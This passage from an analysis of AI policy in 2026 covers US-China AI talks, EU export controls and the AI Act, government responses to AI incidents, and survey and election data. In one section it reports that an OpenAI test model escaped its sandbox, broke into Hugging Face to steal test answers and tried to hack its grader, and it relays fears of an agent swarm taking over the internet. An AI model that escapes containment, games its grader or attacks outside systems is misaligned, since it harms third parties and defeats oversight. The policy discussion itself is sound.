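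In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

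The easiest items came first. Neither country loses ground by setting up a warning channel or exchanging testing methods, so rivals can accept these measures even if they expect to keep racing. Bessent said the military understanding also had "nothing to do with competition". That claim is less convincing, because armies want AI partly to decide faster than their enemies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army was seeking this advantage. Commanders on both sides would be tempted to reduce the human's part in decisions to a quick approval.

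Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said of himself and Xi, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and promised "joint guardrails". During the summit he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he means parallel national rules, but neither government has published a draft of such rules. If Trump is serious, he can hardly cite China as the reason to veto a moderate federal bill, since he says China wants moderate rules too.

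### Europe between the two

In the model, a country with no frontier industry has an A of zero and should regulate however small the risk. The EU is close to this case, which fits its decision to regulate first, though its developers' interests nearly changed the result in 2023. Europeans would suffer from a disaster that began in California or Hangzhou, but the EU's rules do little to prevent one unless American and Chinese developers change their conduct to comply.

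The race between the United States and China affects Europe through its sales of chip-making machines. ASML, the EU's strongest company in the AI supply chain, expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. The Match Act would also affect its German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which summarises a Politico report. Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek financial newspaper, adds from the same report that American allies would get 150 days to bring their controls into line with Washington's. After that, Washington would impose its own rules on their companies.

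European officials complained to the White House, which replied that the bill was Congress's idea. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, not impose them on one another, but he privately urged ministers to keep a low profile to avoid a backlash. The EU also has an internal difficulty because Brussels runs trade policy while national governments decide on export controls. The Commission faces similar American pressure over its planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

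European leaders want to depend less on others, and their plans could pull the EU further into the race. The Commission's first large plan, announced in February 2025, aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses a third of this capacity, a training run at one centre would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three and a half days.

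If the plans succeed, European developers will train many more models that carry the full safety duties, and Europe will have an A of its own to protect. The Commission has reason to notice the conflict, because one vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, both oversees the AI Office and promotes European models. So far the pressure has mostly affected other parts of the Act, by delaying its high-risk rules. A stronger European industry would make it easier for the Commission to punish American companies, but it would also give France and Germany more of their own developers to defend.

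## Do accidents and voters move governments to act?

Competition with China gives American leaders a reason to delay regulation, but an accident or angry voters might outweigh it. In 2026 the same shocks reached Brussels, Beijing and Washington within about two months, so we can compare their responses. The comparison is imperfect because the companies involved and the best-known victim were American, so Chinese and European officials were mostly watching a foreign accident.

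### A break-in, a resignation and an appeal

In July OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack, with the model's safeguards switched off. The model escaped its sealed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the test answers (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the model was its own.

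About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the automation of AI development. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for a later slowdown, but were not asking for an immediate one, Fortune (2026) reported.

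On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had spent three years training models at the two companies, including four months at Anthropic, and he left before he owned any Anthropic shares. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore better evidence of alarm inside the industry than of any particular failure.

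Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective", even trying to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

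His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that they comply.

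Amodei did not want to stop training. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he argued that an extra year or two would now be useful. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario," and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote, "Dario is right," according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026).

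### Vance's Trojan horse

Vice President JD Vance accepted on 14 September that AI carried risks, but he found it odd that so many companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like a Trojan horse, CBS News reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the companies wanted competition law suspended so that they could form a cartel, and that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

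Amodei's essay gives the critics some support. He promised that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a regulator would normally be suspicious of competitors who proposed to coordinate on those terms.

The suspicion is much weaker against Amodei's first step, letting outsiders watch a company's training runs, because this is burdensome and embarrassing for the company and doesn't keep anyone else out of the market. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Those limits would first restrict the companies closest to self-improving AI, including his own.

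Sacks's point about lawsuits supports his position more than the executives', because fear of liability gives a company a reason to slow down even if its competitors don't. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. If Amodei is right about the scale of the danger, the threat of lawsuits is too weak to prevent the worst cases.

### What the governments did next

The table lists the main steps from the week of the first disclosure to early December. The last column separates plans that existed before the shocks from steps that the shocks plausibly caused.

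| Date | Who | Step | Planned or prompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | EU | Rules on how the Commission may test models | Planned; adopted the day before OpenAI's admission |
| 23 July | US | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Timing perhaps prompted; text probably older |
| 27 July | EU | Amended AI Act in force by this date, delaying high-risk rules | Planned |
| 2 August | EU | The Commission can fine frontier developers | Planned since 2024 |
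| Early August | US | Voluntary security reviews before release | Planned; Trump had signed the order before the breach |
| 24 August | EU | First requests for information | Planned |
| 14 September | China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Date planned; some contents prompted |
| 16 September | US | Senator Kennedy tries to pass a shutdown bill | Prompted |
| 23 September | US | Sanders and Casar launch their superintelligence ban | Prompted |
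| 24–25 September | US and China | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents | Talks planned; the channel plausibly prompted |
| 29 September | US | White House accord with six companies | Prompted |
| October | EU | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their breaches | Prompted |
| 3 November | China | Economic planners promise faster AI legislation | Planned; officials had said much the same in May |
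| 16 November | China | Party journal warns of a threat to human survival | Plausibly prompted |
| 19 November | US | Representative Trahan offers a stricter FRONTIER Act | Prompted by the shocks, the elections or both |
| 4 December | EU | Bloomberg reports planned proceedings against both companies | Prompted |

A step taken soon after an accident may not be a response to it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI's admission, but most of the text was probably ready beforehand. The bill exempts incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test, so anyone drafting a bill because of that breach would have been unlikely to include the exemption.

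China's TC260 had published a version of its Framework every September since 2024, so the date of the 2026 version is not evidence that the Hugging Face accident prompted it. However, the 2026 list of incidents includes test escapes that closely match that case. The accident seems to have changed what the committee wrote, though the Framework is still only guidance.

The White House accord is the clearest American response. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", and on 24 September he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). On 29 September he signed the accord, a pact on AI safety, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised outside audits, board oversight and controls to keep their models from hacking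 into systems, and these controls fit the events of the summer.

Trump called the pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but no government body can punish a company that breaks it. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). Amodei described the pact as "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Either the alarm or the wish to avoid a law could have produced the one-page document.

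In Europe, the breaches gave the Commission specific incidents to question OpenAI and Anthropic about in October, and much more reason to plan proceedings. Its powers took effect on schedule, and it would have sent requests for information even without the breaches. The breaches did not delay the relaxation of the rules on high-risk uses, which took effect within a week of OpenAI's admission.

The shocks do not seem to have prompted any of the new legal duties that took effect in these months. The EU had prepared its measures long before. China's tighter checks on phones with pre-installed agents, announced in November, appear to follow from its May policy on agents. The shocks led to speeches, bills, questions and a voluntary pact.

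Four months is too short to conclude that accidents do not produce laws. Even the Digital Omnibus, a quick law by EU standards, took twice as long. The responses so far suggest that an accident first speeds up what officials can already do without anyone else's agreement. The Commission could write to OpenAI and the president could sign a pact, but a senator who wanted a law needed 59 colleagues to support it.

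### What people wanted before the shocks

A survey experiment from December 2025 gives a baseline for public opinion seven months before the Hugging Face breach. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 per country.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on workplaces, policing and warfare. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. This let them measure how much each feature affected the choice.

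Respondents cared most about safety, choosing proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

The gap was wider than 12 points when people had to choose between the two aims. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If the overall shares were 56% and 44%, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the pairs in which the aims differed, and the innovation proposal about 40%.

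| | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| China | Leans to safety, but could be chance | Governments | National |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
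| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |

Public preferences on AI do not match the laws. Americans put safety first about as firmly as Germans did, yet Germans are covered by binding rules on frontier AI and Americans have no federal ones. General support for regulating AI was among the highest in China and the United States, whose governments have taken very different approaches. A strict rule may need public support to survive, but public opinion can't explain which of the three governments has one.

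Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite, meaning people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. The elite preferred safety to innovation less strongly than everyone else. The survey did not include legislators, but if officials and legislators resemble this elite, the weaker preference could partly explain why they worry more than voters do about slowing AI down. The elite also preferred governments to technology firms more strongly than others did, so their views can't explain why Washington chose to let companies police themselves.

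The survey covered AI at work, in policing and in war, but not engineered pandemics or models that escape tests. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, so the events of 2026 may have widened the gap. Lundgren and Tallberg point to nuclear power, where accidents have changed what people want from regulators.

### The November elections

The elections of 3 November were the first national elections in the US since the shocks. According to Lau and colleagues, an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They conclude that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy.

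The poll supports a mandate to do something about AI, but it is weak evidence of support for rules on frontier AI. It combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Voters who said the subject mattered could also have been on either side, since a worker hoping for construction jobs at a data centre could have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. The Democrats may also have won for other reasons, such as high energy prices, which The Korea Times described in September as an issue that could affect the vote.

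Ballot measures on data centres record opposition more directly, but voters are deciding only whether to allow a building. A resident who wants the most powerful AI as soon as possible might vote no because of the noise, the water use or the electricity bill, while a neighbour who fears losing control of AI might vote yes because the county needs the tax revenue. If the measure fails, the developer can build elsewhere and train the same model, which would be no safer. A frontier rule would not lower the county's electricity bills.

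Members of Congress seem to have understood the difference, since the bill the Senate advanced after the elections dealt with data centres' power costs, not frontier models.

The elections may matter sooner in the states. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30, and won full control of six more state governments. They also gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which would matter if the FRONTIER Act passed with its provision for state enforcement. Without a federal law, the new state governments could write their own frontier rules, though many Democratic candidates had campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance.

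### How alarm reaches the people who decide

In the United States, public concern affects government mainly through elections, and politicians noticed it quickly. In September former President Barack Obama told Democratic donors that AI should move to the centre of the party's agenda in Congress and in the 2028 presidential campaign. Concern also crosses party lines. CBS News reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders attended the same Washington assembly that month. This fits the survey, in which left-right ideology made no difference to the kinds of rules people preferred.

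But the American route is slow. Voters angry about the July breach could not replace any member of Congress until November, and the winners take office in January. The president will not face voters again, so he has less reason to care what they think than House members who will be on the ballot in 2028. Voters can therefore change who sets the agenda in Congress, but the president keeps his veto.

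European voters have less direct influence over the Commission. They elect the Parliament, next in 2029, and the national governments that sit in the Council. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only with a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. Public concern reaches the Commission through the press, members of Parliament and campaign groups. Soares reported that after the breach the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence". Four members of Parliament later criticised the gap in the law on testing.

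This indirect pressure may be enough because the AI Act is already in force. European campaigners need to persuade a few commissioners to use an existing power, which is much easier than winning majorities in both chambers of Congress and a president's signature. But if the Commission loses a fight over the research exemption, closing the gap would take new legislation, which would need the support of the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments.

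China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders fear unrest, so they watch public opinion closely and also shape it. The CAC regulates both AI and what people post about it, so a wave of alarm on Chinese social media partly reflects what the regulator has chosen to tolerate. The survey answers are also hard to interpret. Chinese respondents supported regulation, preferred government authority and wanted national rules, which is what their government offers. Policy may follow opinion, propaganda may have shaped opinion, or respondents may have given the answers that felt safe.

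China's economic ambitions probably limit how much alarm its leaders will tolerate. WVIA reported that the government wants AI-powered technology to reach 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030. Officials could let the public hear about escaped American models because the story made American companies look reckless. They would have good reason to suppress a similar story about a laboratory in Hangzhou.

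The summer of 2026 is therefore a poor test of Angela Huyue Zhang's theory that Beijing cracks down abruptly after a scare, because the scare was foreign and Chinese leaders could respond by criticising the Americans. If a Chinese model attacked a Chinese hospital, officials might punish the whole industry while hiding the cause from the public, and outsiders would have to infer from the crackdown that an accident had happened.
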